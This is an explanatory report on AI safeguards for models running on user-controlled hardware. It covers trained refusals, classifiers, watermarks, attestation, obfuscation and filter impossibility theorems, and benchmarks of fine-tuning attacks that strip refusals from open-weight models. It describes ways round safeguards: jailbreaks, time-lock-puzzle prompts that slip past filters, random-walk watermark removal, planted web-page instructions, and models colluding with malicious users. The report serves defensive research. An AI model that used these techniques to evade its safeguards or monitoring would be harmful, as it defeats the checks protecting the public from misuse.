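# Safety safeguards for AI models that run on hardware users control

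## Who controls the machine and what the safeguards are

Safeguards for AI models are measures developers take to keep a model from helping with serious harm, to make its output recognisable afterwards, and to find and block people who misuse it. Companies designed most of them for models that run in data centres, where customers send and receive text but have no direct access to the computer running the model. The same kinds of model also run on user-controlled hardware, meaning a phone, PC or home server whose owner can inspect and change the software and open the case. Many of these are open-weight models, whose developers have published the parameters, or weights (the billions of numbers that training produces), for anyone to download, run and modify.

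When a model moves to hardware its user controls, the effect on each safeguard depends mainly on where that safeguard runs. Some of the protection is in the model's weights and moves with them. The rest is separate software that someone has to run.

### One request to a hosted chatbot

Suppose a user asks a hosted chatbot to find a flaw in a widely used mail program and write code that exploits it. The user might be a security engineer with good reasons, or a criminal.

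The first safeguard is the model itself, which the developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. This training changes the model's weights somewhat, so there is no separate program to switch off. But the model doesn't always refuse. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of the safety work on its Astra model, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one attempt in twelve for other safeguards to catch.

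The usual additional safeguard is an output classifier, also called a filter or guardrail, which is a separate program or model that checks text or images and blocks those it judges harmful. It runs beside the model on the provider's servers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that check both the request and the answer. When a classifier blocks a request to the company's Claude Fable 5, the request goes to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which studies the same kind of defence, the classifier checks an answer together with the conversation around it, because a user can ask for harmful material in a disguised form that looks harmless by itself. A check that needs more computation runs only on content that a lighter check has flagged. The system also includes probes, which use the model's internal numbers as it computes and so need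 access to the machine that runs it.

If the model does answer, the text may carry a watermark, a statistical pattern that a detector can find later. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, normally using a random number to choose each one from a list of likely candidates. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company instead makes the choice depend on a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can test for it. The watermark is weaker in short passages, plain facts and most code because they leave the model few free choices.

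A text watermark is added during sampling, after the model's weights have produced the probabilities for the next token. Even on a provider's own servers, the watermark can depend on how sampling is set up. Anthropic's support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that some older Claude models may not mark text reliably when a customer changes the sampling settings. Image files get a provenance signature, a cryptographic record attached to the file that identifies the device or program that made it. Converting or re-saving the file can remove this signature.

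Claude's watermark carries no information about the user, so the provider needs a log of who asked what in order to link suspicious requests. A request for an exploit may look like ordinary debugging on its own, but not alongside the user's previous forty requests. OpenAI and Anthropic both count this kind of after-the-fact analysis among their layers of defence.

The last check is on the account. OpenAI tells developers that it sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly crosses the high-risk threshold gets errors and a warning email, and if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, it loses access to the model. Developers can attach a stable identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI block one user without blocking the others. The identifiers are optional, and OpenAI relies on the developer to keep a blocked user from returning under a new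 account.

Of these controls only refusal training lives in the weights. The others are server-side safeguards, controls that run on machines the provider operates. Anthropic's own product line gives some idea of how much they contribute: Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both released in June 2026, share one underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. (Some of the difference may still lie in training, since Anthropic counts trained refusals among Fable 5's defences.)

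A provider can also change a server-side safeguard for everybody at once, and users don't have to install anything. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In August, it relaxed the model's biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology queries diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's testing.

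### The same request in three other layouts

In the simplest alternative, the whole model runs on one user's device. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) documents two open-weight models, the smaller of which takes up 12.8 GiB and runs on systems with as little as 16 GB of memory. The downloaded model retains its trained refusals. OpenAI also filtered the training data, especially for hazardous biosecurity material, and whatever the filter removed is missing from every copy. The download does not include the provider's classifiers, log or account check.

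OpenAI concedes that determined attackers could fine-tune the models (train them further) to get past the refusals, and that the company could not then add protections or revoke access. Before release, it tested this by fine-tuning the larger model for biological, chemical and cyber tasks, and concluded that the result stayed below its own threshold for High capability. This addresses how dangerous the model can become without its safeguards, but doesn't show that the safeguards will hold.

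*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to powerful models, lists what a host can do that a publisher of weights cannot: monitor use, limit request rates, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that nobody can roll back all existing copies and that a developer cannot guarantee that users will adopt a fix. Some of this loss of control is what people want from open weights. The MAIAM proposal counts private use, independent auditing and adaptation to underserved languages among the benefits.

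A developer could package a classifier or a watermarking routine with a model. Apple and Google supply phones with small models inside operating systems they control. On a PC, the added safeguard would run on the owner's processor with the owner's permissions. Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to remove a safeguard. Tamper evidence is a sign, visible to someone else, that a model, program or device has changed. A wax seal on an envelope provides good tamper evidence but almost no tamper resistance.

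Split inference divides a model's layers, the successive steps that current language models use to process text, among several machines. A machine that computes all or part of an answer for someone else is called a worker. The smaller gpt-oss model has 24 layers, so three strangers could run eight each, much as members of peer-to-peer networks do with other models. The machines would pass along a list of 2,880 numbers for each token. The owner of the middle machine would therefore have no readable text to put through an ordinary filter, and the people at the two ends may have no reason to run one.

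The remaining layout splits the work between a device and a provider's server. The device might answer easy requests itself and send hard ones to the server, or it might compute the model's early layers and leave the rest to the server. The provider can control only what reaches its server, so the protection depends largely on which capabilities it keeps there. For example, the provider can refuse to write a software exploit only if the small model on the user's phone can't write it, because otherwise the request never reaches the server.

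| Control | Hosted model | Whole model on one device | Model split across strangers' devices | Device plus provider's server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Weights on the provider's server | Weights on the owner's disk | A share of the weights on each worker | Weights on both sides |
| Output classifier | Provider's server | Owner's device, if anywhere | A machine that handles the text | Server, for requests that reach it |
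| Watermark | Provider's server | Owner's device, if anywhere | Whichever machine draws the next word | Whichever side draws the next word |
| Log | Provider's storage | Owner's disk, if anywhere | Fragments on separate workers | Server, for requests that reach it |
| Account check | Provider's server | None after the download | A coordinator, if the network has one | Server, for requests that reach it |

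### Whom the safeguard has to stop

An outsider may want to hijack the model on someone's laptop, for example by planting instructions in a web page or an email that the model will read. A classifier on the laptop can be useful against this attack, because nobody with access to the classifier wants to remove it. But the laptop's owner may want exploit code from the model and regard the safeguard as a defect. The same classifier does very little against the owner, who can delete it unless something in the hardware prevents that.

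Whoever runs a worker may cheat the requester, for example by using a smaller model than promised or keeping a copy of the prompt. A reseller between the customer and the provider can cheat in similar ways. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies such intermediaries, called routers. A router ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, so it holds every prompt and answer in readable form. The customer cannot tell the provider's answer from a substitute, so a reseller could swap in a cheaper model or one that does not refuse requests. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem, in which a developer advertises a filter but does not run it.

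Proof of what ran helps the requester catch a cheating worker or reseller, but it doesn't limit what the requester may ask for. A network could therefore be very good at catching dishonest workers and still give an exploit to anyone who asks for one.

The adversaries also differ in how much of the machine they can reach. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, define four attacker profiles for AI that runs on devices outside the data centre:

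- A1, input and query access: the attacker chooses inputs and observes the outputs that the device exposes by design.
- A2, software control: the attacker controls an application, the operating system or a driver, but nothing inside the protected part of the processor.
- A3, device capture: the attacker holds the device and can read its storage, use its debugging interfaces, measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions, and attempt limited fault injection (disturbing the chip to provoke errors).
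- A4, laboratory access: the attacker can also take the chip out of its package and probe its circuits.

The attacker levels are only roughly ordered. An A2 attacker can carry out some fault attacks because they need only software, and an A3 attacker does not automatically control the protected code in the device. Oesch and colleagues also want every security claim to state the limits it assumes on the attacker's queries or measurements, time, equipment, and captured devices.

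Their examples are drones, sensors and heart monitors, which an attacker may or may not capture. An owner who wants to remove a safeguard has A2 and A3 access from the day of purchase. The outsider with the poisoned web page has A1. People who run workers at home have A2 and A3 access to those machines, while a reseller on rented servers may have only A2. Very few people have an A4 laboratory, but that does little to keep weights secret, since one person who extracts them can publish them for everybody else.

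### Protected hardware and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that the rest of the system, including the operating system, is not supposed to read or change. This makes it the obvious place for a safeguard on a machine whose owner may be hostile. Oesch and colleagues say that TEE isolation protects against A2 and some A3 attackers, but that resisting A4 attackers requires a physical protection boundary, which must be justified separately.

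Isolation alone does not show a remote party which program is running inside. Attestation provides that information in a statement signed by a hardware key.

1. The platform loads the program into the TEE and computes a cryptographic hash of it, the measurement. A hash is a short fingerprint, and in practice any change to the code produces a different one.
2. The remote party sends a nonce, a fresh random value, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one.
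3. The hardware signs the measurement and the nonce with a protected key whose certificate traces back to the platform's vendor.
4. The remote party checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurement with the value it expects, ideally one that it computed by building the published source code itself.

The program can add its own data to the signed statement. Xie and colleagues add the key of the encrypted connection, which ties the statement to the current session. Jin and colleagues tie the statement to a particular answer. Their public program *f*, which includes the filter, takes a question *x* and a secret input *s*, the developer's agent, and produces an answer *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*). The signed statement contains the measurement *m* of *f* and the value *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*). Anyone who has *x* and *r* can recompute *d* and confirm that this program gave this answer to this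 question.

Attestation proves "code identity, not benignity", as Xie and colleagues put it, so a flawed filter can still have a valid measurement. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent whose developer has found prompts that slip past the filter. The agent can present a genuine proof that the filter ran and still mislead its readers. A measurement is also a snapshot, as Oesch and colleagues point out, so evidence that a device stored the right model does not prove that a later answer came from it.

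In both of these systems a user checks a provider. The customer of an attested router refuses to send a prompt until the measurement matches, and the reader of a bot's advice verifies that the promised filter ran. To enforce a safeguard on user-controlled hardware, the provider has to check the user's machine instead. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes almost exactly this case. A manufacturer sells devices that contain a machine-learning model and wants to hide the model's details from attackers, "potentially the customer themselves". The device (the attester) sends evidence about itself to a verifier, which appraises it. The manufacturer's service (the relying party) releases the model or a decryption key only if the result is satisfactory. The manufacturer in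 this example is protecting intellectual property, but the same check could be used to withhold a model from any device that lacks a required filter.

The reversal gives control of the chip to the person with the strongest motive to defeat it. Jin and colleagues trust Amazon's cloud to measure the code correctly and guard the signing keys, and Xie and colleagues exclude from their threat model physical attacks that read secrets from a chip's emissions. These assumptions are reasonable for a data centre but much harder to justify for a PC on its owner's desk, so the two systems' security results do not carry over. A provider can refuse to release another key, but a released key is hard to take back, and Oesch and colleagues note that revocation cannot recall weights that someone has already extracted. Providers have no such control over an open-weight model, because the PC's owner needs no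 key to run it.

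## What has been proved about hiding code, filtering and marking text

A provider that can't rely on special hardware might try to protect a safeguard in software, by scrambling the program so that users can run it but can't understand or alter it. Cryptographers call this program obfuscation, and they have proved many results about when it is possible. There are also theorems about filters and watermarks. How far each result applies to a real phone or PC depends on its assumptions.

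### Hiding a program from its owner

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, treat an obfuscator *O* as a compiler. It turns a program *P* into a new program *O*(*P*) that computes the same function without being vastly larger or slower. The new program should also be a "virtual black box": whatever someone can efficiently work out from its code, they could also work out by feeding inputs to *P* and reading the outputs. Formally, for every efficient attacker *A* there must be an efficient simulator *S*, which can only query *P*, such that

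|Pr[*A*(*O*(*P*)) = 1] − Pr[*S* outputs 1 after querying *P*]| ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the program grows. The attacker here outputs a single bit, so the obfuscator only has to hide yes-or-no facts that queries don't already reveal. A watermark key inside such a program would be as hard to extract as one on a provider's server.

In 2001, Barak and colleagues first presented a proof that no obfuscator can do this for every program. The proof starts with two small programs that share two random secrets, *a* and *b*, each *k* bits long. Program *C* outputs *b* when its input is *a*, and zeros otherwise. Program *D* takes another program as its input, runs it on *a*, and outputs 1 if the result is *b*.

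Someone who can only query the two programs has about a one in 2^*k* chance of guessing *a* on each attempt. Without a correct guess, *C* looks exactly like a program that always outputs zeros. But someone who has the code, however scrambled, can learn more than queries reveal by running *D* on *C*, which outputs 1, while the all-zero program would almost certainly produce a 0. The last step combines *C* and *D* into one program with a switch between them, which extends the result to obfuscating a single program.

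Giving the obfuscator unlimited computing time or letting the new program make occasional mistakes doesn't help. Barak and colleagues also constructed signature and encryption schemes that meet the standard definitions of security, but anyone can compute the secret key from any program that uses it. So a provider can't rely on a general-purpose obfuscator to protect a key inside an arbitrary program.

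It might still be possible to hide a particular filter or key. Barak and colleagues call their own counterexample "somewhat contrived" and leave open the possibility of methods that protect a narrower class of useful programs. Ordinary commercial obfuscation has the more modest aim of tamper resistance, which means slowing reverse engineers down. Experiments are needed to measure how much tamper resistance a product has.

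Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, now called indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). It requires that if two programs have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell which one an obfuscated version came from. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed how to build iO from four assumptions that cryptographers had long studied for other purposes. One is that large systems of linear equations are hard to solve when they contain small random errors. Earlier constructions needed new assumptions, several of which researchers broke.

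The definition of iO doesn't guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden, but it can still imply that some do. Suppose a provider obfuscates a model and its filter as one program. If some program of the same size gives the same answers and refusals but contains no recoverable knowledge of how to write exploits, the obfuscated version won't expose that knowledge either, because nobody can tell the two programs apart after obfuscation. The definition doesn't establish whether such a program exists for a given language model.

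Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) also takes far too much computing time to be practical. According to *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020), a post on the blog Schneier on Security about the theoretical advance, fairly simple calculations would take several days. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025, revised June 2026) still describes iO as "far from practical". Suegami, Bottazzi and Park estimate that they made one slow step at least 2^118 times faster, and it now accounts for less than 10^−31 per cent of the estimated running time. Even if that step took only a nanosecond, the whole evaluation would need more than 10^24 seconds of computing, over two million times the age of the universe.

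The people working on this expect to do much better. *Machina iO*, the 2026 roadmap of the Ethereum Foundation research team PSE, sets a target of obfuscating programs with at least 64 bits of input by the third quarter of 2026. Input length matters because, for very short inputs, a developer could simply list every answer in a table. Reaching 64 bits would be a milestone for cryptography, but 64 bits hold only eight characters of plain text, far fewer than a typical chatbot prompt. Suegami and Bottazzi (2025), in *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO*, regard the missing pieces as concrete engineering tasks, provided that the assumptions behind their construction hold. They aim to obfuscate one fixed circuit for private blockchain applications, a much smaller job than obfuscating a language model.

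No known theorem requires the overhead to stay this high. In *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, Lu, Mazor and colleagues (2026) proved, under a standard assumption about hard problems, that obfuscating a program written as a circuit of *s* logic gates must add at least on the order of *s*/log *s* gates. For a million gates, that is roughly 50,000 more, up to a constant factor, which would be quite practical.

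Even if obfuscation took little computation, users could still run an open-weight model without the filter. To prevent this, the provider would have to keep the weights secret and obfuscate the model together with the filter, and the model is much larger than the filter. Users could then still try any number of prompts on the combined program without risking an account ban. For now, protected hardware is a more practical way to hide code from a machine's owner.

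### Filters that are weaker than the model

A prompt filter can miss harmful prompts even if nobody removes it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt. This holds even if the filter's designers can query the model as often as they like during training. The proof assumes that the finished filter can't inspect the model's internals and must let innocent prompts through.

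The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Someone can create such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of computation, even with many processors. In the classic version, the solver must compute *r*^(2^*t*) modulo *n*, where *n* is the product of two large primes. Whoever chose the primes has a shortcut, but everyone else, as far as anyone knows, has to square a number *t* times in a row.

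The proof then runs as follows:

1. The sender encrypts a harmful request under the solution to a puzzle. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't.
2. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits. A text generator needs random bits to choose its words, so the sender supplies these, and the resulting prompt looks just like an innocent one.
3. The model works back from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle and carries out the request.
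4. A fast filter that could tell this prompt from an innocent one would be learning something about the puzzle's solution without the time to solve it, which contradicts the assumption.

Ball and colleagues designed the model in step 3 to behave this way, and they admit that its behaviour is contrived. They have shown that no fast filter is safe for every possible model, but not that the filter on an actual product will fail. They conclude more broadly that filters outside a model's internals cannot make it safe. They point out that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before, as in 2016, when an attacker used a supposedly theoretical flaw in Ethereum smart contracts to steal over $60 million. That is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't show how often ordinary models have such a weakness.

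The theorem gives reason not to expect guarantees from a filter much smaller than its model. The proof depends on the gap in computing power between them, and a phone that already has a language model in memory has little room for a large filter. The gap matters if the model understands some prompts that the filter doesn't, whether or not it can solve puzzles. A filter as capable as the model would remove the gap but roughly double the computation, and Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with such a filter would still use the untrusted model. A filter could instead read the model's internal numbers, as the probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* do, and the theorem does not cover such filters.

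Two further theorems in the same paper concern models that cooperate with a malicious user, through either a shared secret key or the model's public key. Even a filter more powerful than the model can then fail, because it would have to break ordinary encryption. Ball and colleagues accept that such cooperation may be uncommon today. It is easier to imagine with a downloaded model, which the user can retrain.

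Filters that check the answer have an easier task, since they can check what the model wrote. Ball and colleagues prove that these filters can also fail, even when they run for longer than the model, but the proof assumes that the harm in an answer is extremely hard to recognise. Their everyday example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They agree that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore leaves open how well a small filter can detect, for example, plainly written instructions for a known attack.

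A filter could also rewrite every prompt to try to destroy hidden instructions. Ball and colleagues show that this fails if a watermark exists that can survive the same kinds of edits, because a sender can hide instructions in the same way. A separate impossibility theorem concerns how much editing a watermark can survive.

### Whether a watermark can survive rewriting

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions, even if the attacker doesn't know the secret key or which watermarking scheme the provider uses. A watermark is strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without making the text significantly worse. Weak watermarks only have to survive a stated set of changes, such as replacing a limited number of words.

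The first assumption is that the attacker can judge a text's quality, meaning how well it answers the original prompt. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality at least some of the time. Repeated changes must also be able to lead from any good answer to any other reasonably quickly. Mathematicians call this rapid mixing, by analogy with shuffling cards until their original order no longer matters.

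Given both assumptions, the attacker starts from the watermarked text, makes random changes and rejects any that lower the quality. After enough steps, the text is close to a random draw from all the good answers and no longer depends on the starting text or the secret key. A usable detector must rarely flag text that the watermarked model didn't write, so if its false-positive rate is *ε*, it will pass the final text as unmarked with probability about 1 − *ε*.

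The attacker doesn't have to preserve the text's meaning. For example, a student who wants to hide the origin of an essay only needs another essay that would get the same grade.

Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that judging a text is usually no harder than writing it, so a model good enough to write an answer should be able to grade one. They concede that the second assumption fails when a prompt has only one correct answer, but such an answer can't be watermarked either, because a watermark depends on choosing among several good answers. They also tried a version of the attack on three watermarking schemes, using the small model Llama 2 7B, and removed the watermarks with only a slight loss of quality, as judged by GPT-4.

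Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, dispute both assumptions. To test mixing, they took two answers to the same prompt, edited one of them up to a thousand times, and asked language models which answer the edited text came from. Perfect mixing would have reduced the models' accuracy to chance. Instead, the models identified the correct answer in all 4,555 tests, although the hardest four needed a stronger reasoning model.

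That is good evidence against full mixing, but a text can lose its watermark while its subject stays recognisable. Zhang and colleagues need full mixing to guarantee that the attack succeeds against every scheme, but an attacker only has to produce one unmarked text. In the experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues, sentence-by-sentence rewriting removed one of the three watermarks about 75% of the time.

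They also doubt whether small edits can connect all good answers. Turning a story like *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* this way, for example, might require going through many nonsensical versions. This is a fair objection to the proof, but again the attacker doesn't have to change the text that much.

The evidence on judging quality is more damaging to the attack. Harel-Canada and colleagues compared automated judges with human ratings of 795 edited texts. The best judge, a specially trained GPT-4o, reached an F1 score of 77.4%, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, and such mistakes add up over hundreds of edits. Across all combinations of watermark and editing method, the attacks removed the watermark 26.1% of the time on average. The rate fell to 10.5% when counting only texts that human reviewers thought had kept their quality.

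These numbers come from three watermarking schemes and ten volunteer reviewers, and the judges were models from 2024 and early 2025. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that better judges could make the attack viable, as Zhang and colleagues predicted would happen when models improved. The 10.5% therefore reflects the tools of that time and may not be a lasting limit. The theorem also assumes that the attacker has no good unmarked model to use instead, but someone who runs an open-weight model can often skip the watermarking step.

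### Determined attackers and everyone else

All of these theorems concern the worst case. A single program that resists obfuscation rules out a universal obfuscator, and one patient attacker can defeat a strong watermark. The theorems don't show how many of a provider's users would make that effort. A student who pastes in an answer unchanged, for example, has not run the random-walk attack that would remove the watermark. Zhang and colleagues still think weak watermarks are worth having, because they make it harder to cheat on assignments and produce misinformation, and they help developers keep AI-written text out of training data.

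A few determined people matter more when others can reuse their work. Each student who wants to remove a watermark has to process every new essay or find a tool that does it. Someone who extracts a model's weights or strips out its refusals only has to publish the result once for others to use it.

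## Experiments on refusals stored in the weights

A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but the user can change the weights that store them. Researchers have run many experiments to see how much of a model's refusal behaviour survives such changes.

### Why a model can unlearn a refusal

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, when they learn to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Refusal training comes later and uses far fewer examples. It makes certain answers unlikely without necessarily erasing the knowledge behind them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Samyak Jain and colleagues, who found in 2023 that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. A little more training on a related task can bring those abilities back.

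Someone who downloads a model can train it further toward a different goal, or leave the weights unchanged and alter the numbers the model computes as it runs. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A developer can only hope to make the refusals harder to remove, so that removing them takes more time, data or skill than most people have, or ruins the model.

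### Training a model to keep its refusals

In 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR, a method that rehearses the attack in advance. During safety training, the developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes a copy of the model, checks how badly the altered copy behaves, and adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack achieves less. In outline, the developer looks for weights *θ* that minimise

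*L*_safe(attack(*θ*)) + *λ* · *L*_useful(*θ*).

Here attack(*θ*) stands for the weights after simulated tampering. The first term is large when the tampered model misbehaves, the second is large when the untampered model does badly at ordinary tasks, and *λ* sets the balance between them. A later method, Booster, simulates only one step of harmful training and penalises weights from which that step would make a lot of progress.

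Other methods work on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a prompt. Circuit breaking trains the model so that the activations for harmful examples are at right angles to their original ones, while those for harmless examples stay much the same. This is supposed to scramble the model's processing of harmful requests. Contrastive representation learning (CRL) pushes the activations for different harmful prompts close together, so that the model can't distinguish the prompts well enough to give a detailed answer. Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the activations to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway.

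All of these methods prepare a model for attacks its developer thought of. Casper and colleagues note that each method that rehearses attacks covers only a narrow class of them, and suggest that rehearsing a wider variety might help.

### Nine kinds of tampering on 21 models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same set of attacks. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had at most about 8 billion parameters, small enough that many would fit on an ordinary PC. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened with TAR, circuit breaking, CRL, LAT or ReFAT. ReFAT trains a model while simulating an attack on its internal signal for refusing.

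Six of the nine kinds of tampering train the model on harmful examples. They differ in how many weights they change, what language the examples are in and how the requests are framed. A seventh changes the model's internal numbers but not its weights. The other two train the model on harmless text, as an owner might to adapt it for ordinary use. For each of the eight kinds that involve training, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings per model.

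They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with a scoring method. A judge model (GPT-4o-mini) decides whether each answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. With *r* = 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the score is

(1 − *r*) × [(*specific* − 1) + (*convincing* − 1)] / 8.

A refusal therefore scores 0, and a fully detailed, convincing answer scores 1.

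To measure usefulness, they gave each model 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning with ten options per question. For each model, they reported the most harmful setting that lowered its score on this test by no more than 10%. Without this limit, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B got only 18% of the questions right, down from 59%. A model that has lost that much ability isn't much help to a criminal, even if it agrees to every request.

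Even with the limit, every model had a worst-case score above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. For most models, the most severe attack belonged to a family called jailbreak-tuning. But the six kinds of harmful training all averaged between 0.76 and 0.84, so an attacker wouldn't have needed to choose among them carefully.

TAR held up best among the five hardened models, lowering the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. After malicious tampering, the TAR model still refused 38% of the time on average, compared with 10% for the undefended version. But TAR also made the model much less capable. Before any tampering, it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with roughly 45% for the undefended model and about 10% for random guessing. The low score was partly a formatting problem, because the model often wrote out an answer without giving its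 letter, but it rose only to 24% when a second model graded the answers more generously. Few people, and certainly no attacker, would choose this model over a normal one of the same size.

CRL kept the model's general ability but gave almost no protection against deliberate attacks. Its worst-case score was 0.87, and its average under malicious tampering was 0.85, the same as the undefended model's. It did help against training on harmless text, lowering the average score from 0.35 to 0.26.

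Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models with 8 billion parameters:

| Defence | Average harmfulness after malicious tampering | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of the undefended score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | No collapse like that of CTRL or T-Vaccine |
| TAR | 0.79 instead of 0.85 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct; no effect on the other two | No collapse like that of CTRL or T-Vaccine |
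| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Still at least 0.70 on the Llama models | MMLU-Pro fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 on the Llama models |

The defences ran with the settings from their original papers, and some were designed for weaker attackers, which might explain these results. So Hossain and colleagues tuned two of them, Booster and a version of TAR, against an attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. Booster cut that attack's score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but every version of both defences still ended at 0.82 or higher against the full-strength attack. Booster might therefore be useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model and can limit what they do, whereas the owner of a PC faces no such limits.

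Model size doesn't seem to offer much protection either. In a smaller set of tests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 under an attack where its 8-billion-parameter relative scored 0.83. The smallest Qwen model looked somewhat safer than the 8-billion-parameter one (0.76 against 0.84 on average), but it refused about as often. Its score was lower because its answers were vaguer and less convincing. A developer of a phone-sized model could easily mistake the lower score for tamper resistance.

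### Why earlier tests disagreed

According to Casper and colleagues, papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile training. When other researchers test these defences, the best last only several hundred training steps.

Results differ partly because researchers have measured different things. Hossain and colleagues compared the original evaluations of four defences, including TAR and LAT, and found no standard set of safety and usefulness tests. Results also depend on the attack settings. A weak defence can look strong if the attack's learning rate is too low. It can also look strong if the rate is so high that it damages the model badly and nobody checks whether the model is still useful to the attacker. Casper and colleagues add that researchers measure the attacker's effort in different units, such as steps, tokens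 or computing power, which makes their claims hard to compare.

The results can also depend on the scoring model. When Hossain and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with a smaller judge, the TAR model averaged 0.41 under malicious tampering, an apparently large improvement on the undefended model's 0.76. For a model that anyone can download, the worst case is more informative than the average, because an attacker can keep the worst version and discard the others.

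Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, reported from the start that it lowered accuracy on MMLU, an easier version of MMLU-Pro, from 67.3% to 54.7%. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to compare against TAR in their own experiments because it was delicate and needed a lot of compute, and because two outside groups had found that it held up poorly against fine-tuning and made the model less fluent.

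### Leaving the knowledge out

If refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in place, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats.

The developers' filter had two stages. First, a simple program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. Over 90% of the collection passed this check, which took very little computation. A small classifier could then identify which of the flagged documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model. In the strictest version, the developers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents, undoubtedly including plenty of harmless biology.

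O'Brien and colleagues tested the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless biology questions that stand in for more dangerous knowledge. Because a model can get 46% of the original multiple-choice test right by always choosing the longest answer, they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version in which the model doesn't see the options side by side. On that harder version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance, and they showed no noticeable loss of general ability.

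O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the filtered knowledge. The filtered models remained substantially resistant after 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the earlier defences could withstand. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking. An attack on the models' internal numbers worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but not on the harder version. The researchers suspect it taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice tests.

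Teaching the models false information about biological threats gave no clear benefit over filtering, and further training the filtered models on the false documents often raised their test scores. Perhaps the documents made the models more familiar with the subject or with the kind of question in the test.

OpenAI had much less success with a milder version of filtering. For gpt-oss, it reused an existing filter and roughly halved the amount of data drawn from several biology collections. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data hadn't been reduced this way. After they trained both to stop refusing, the two performed about equally well on biology tests. This result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a capable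 model can still learn a lot from half a collection. But a developer's statement that it filtered the training data is of little use to outsiders unless the developer also says how much it removed and what the model can still do.

### Hacking skill is harder to leave out

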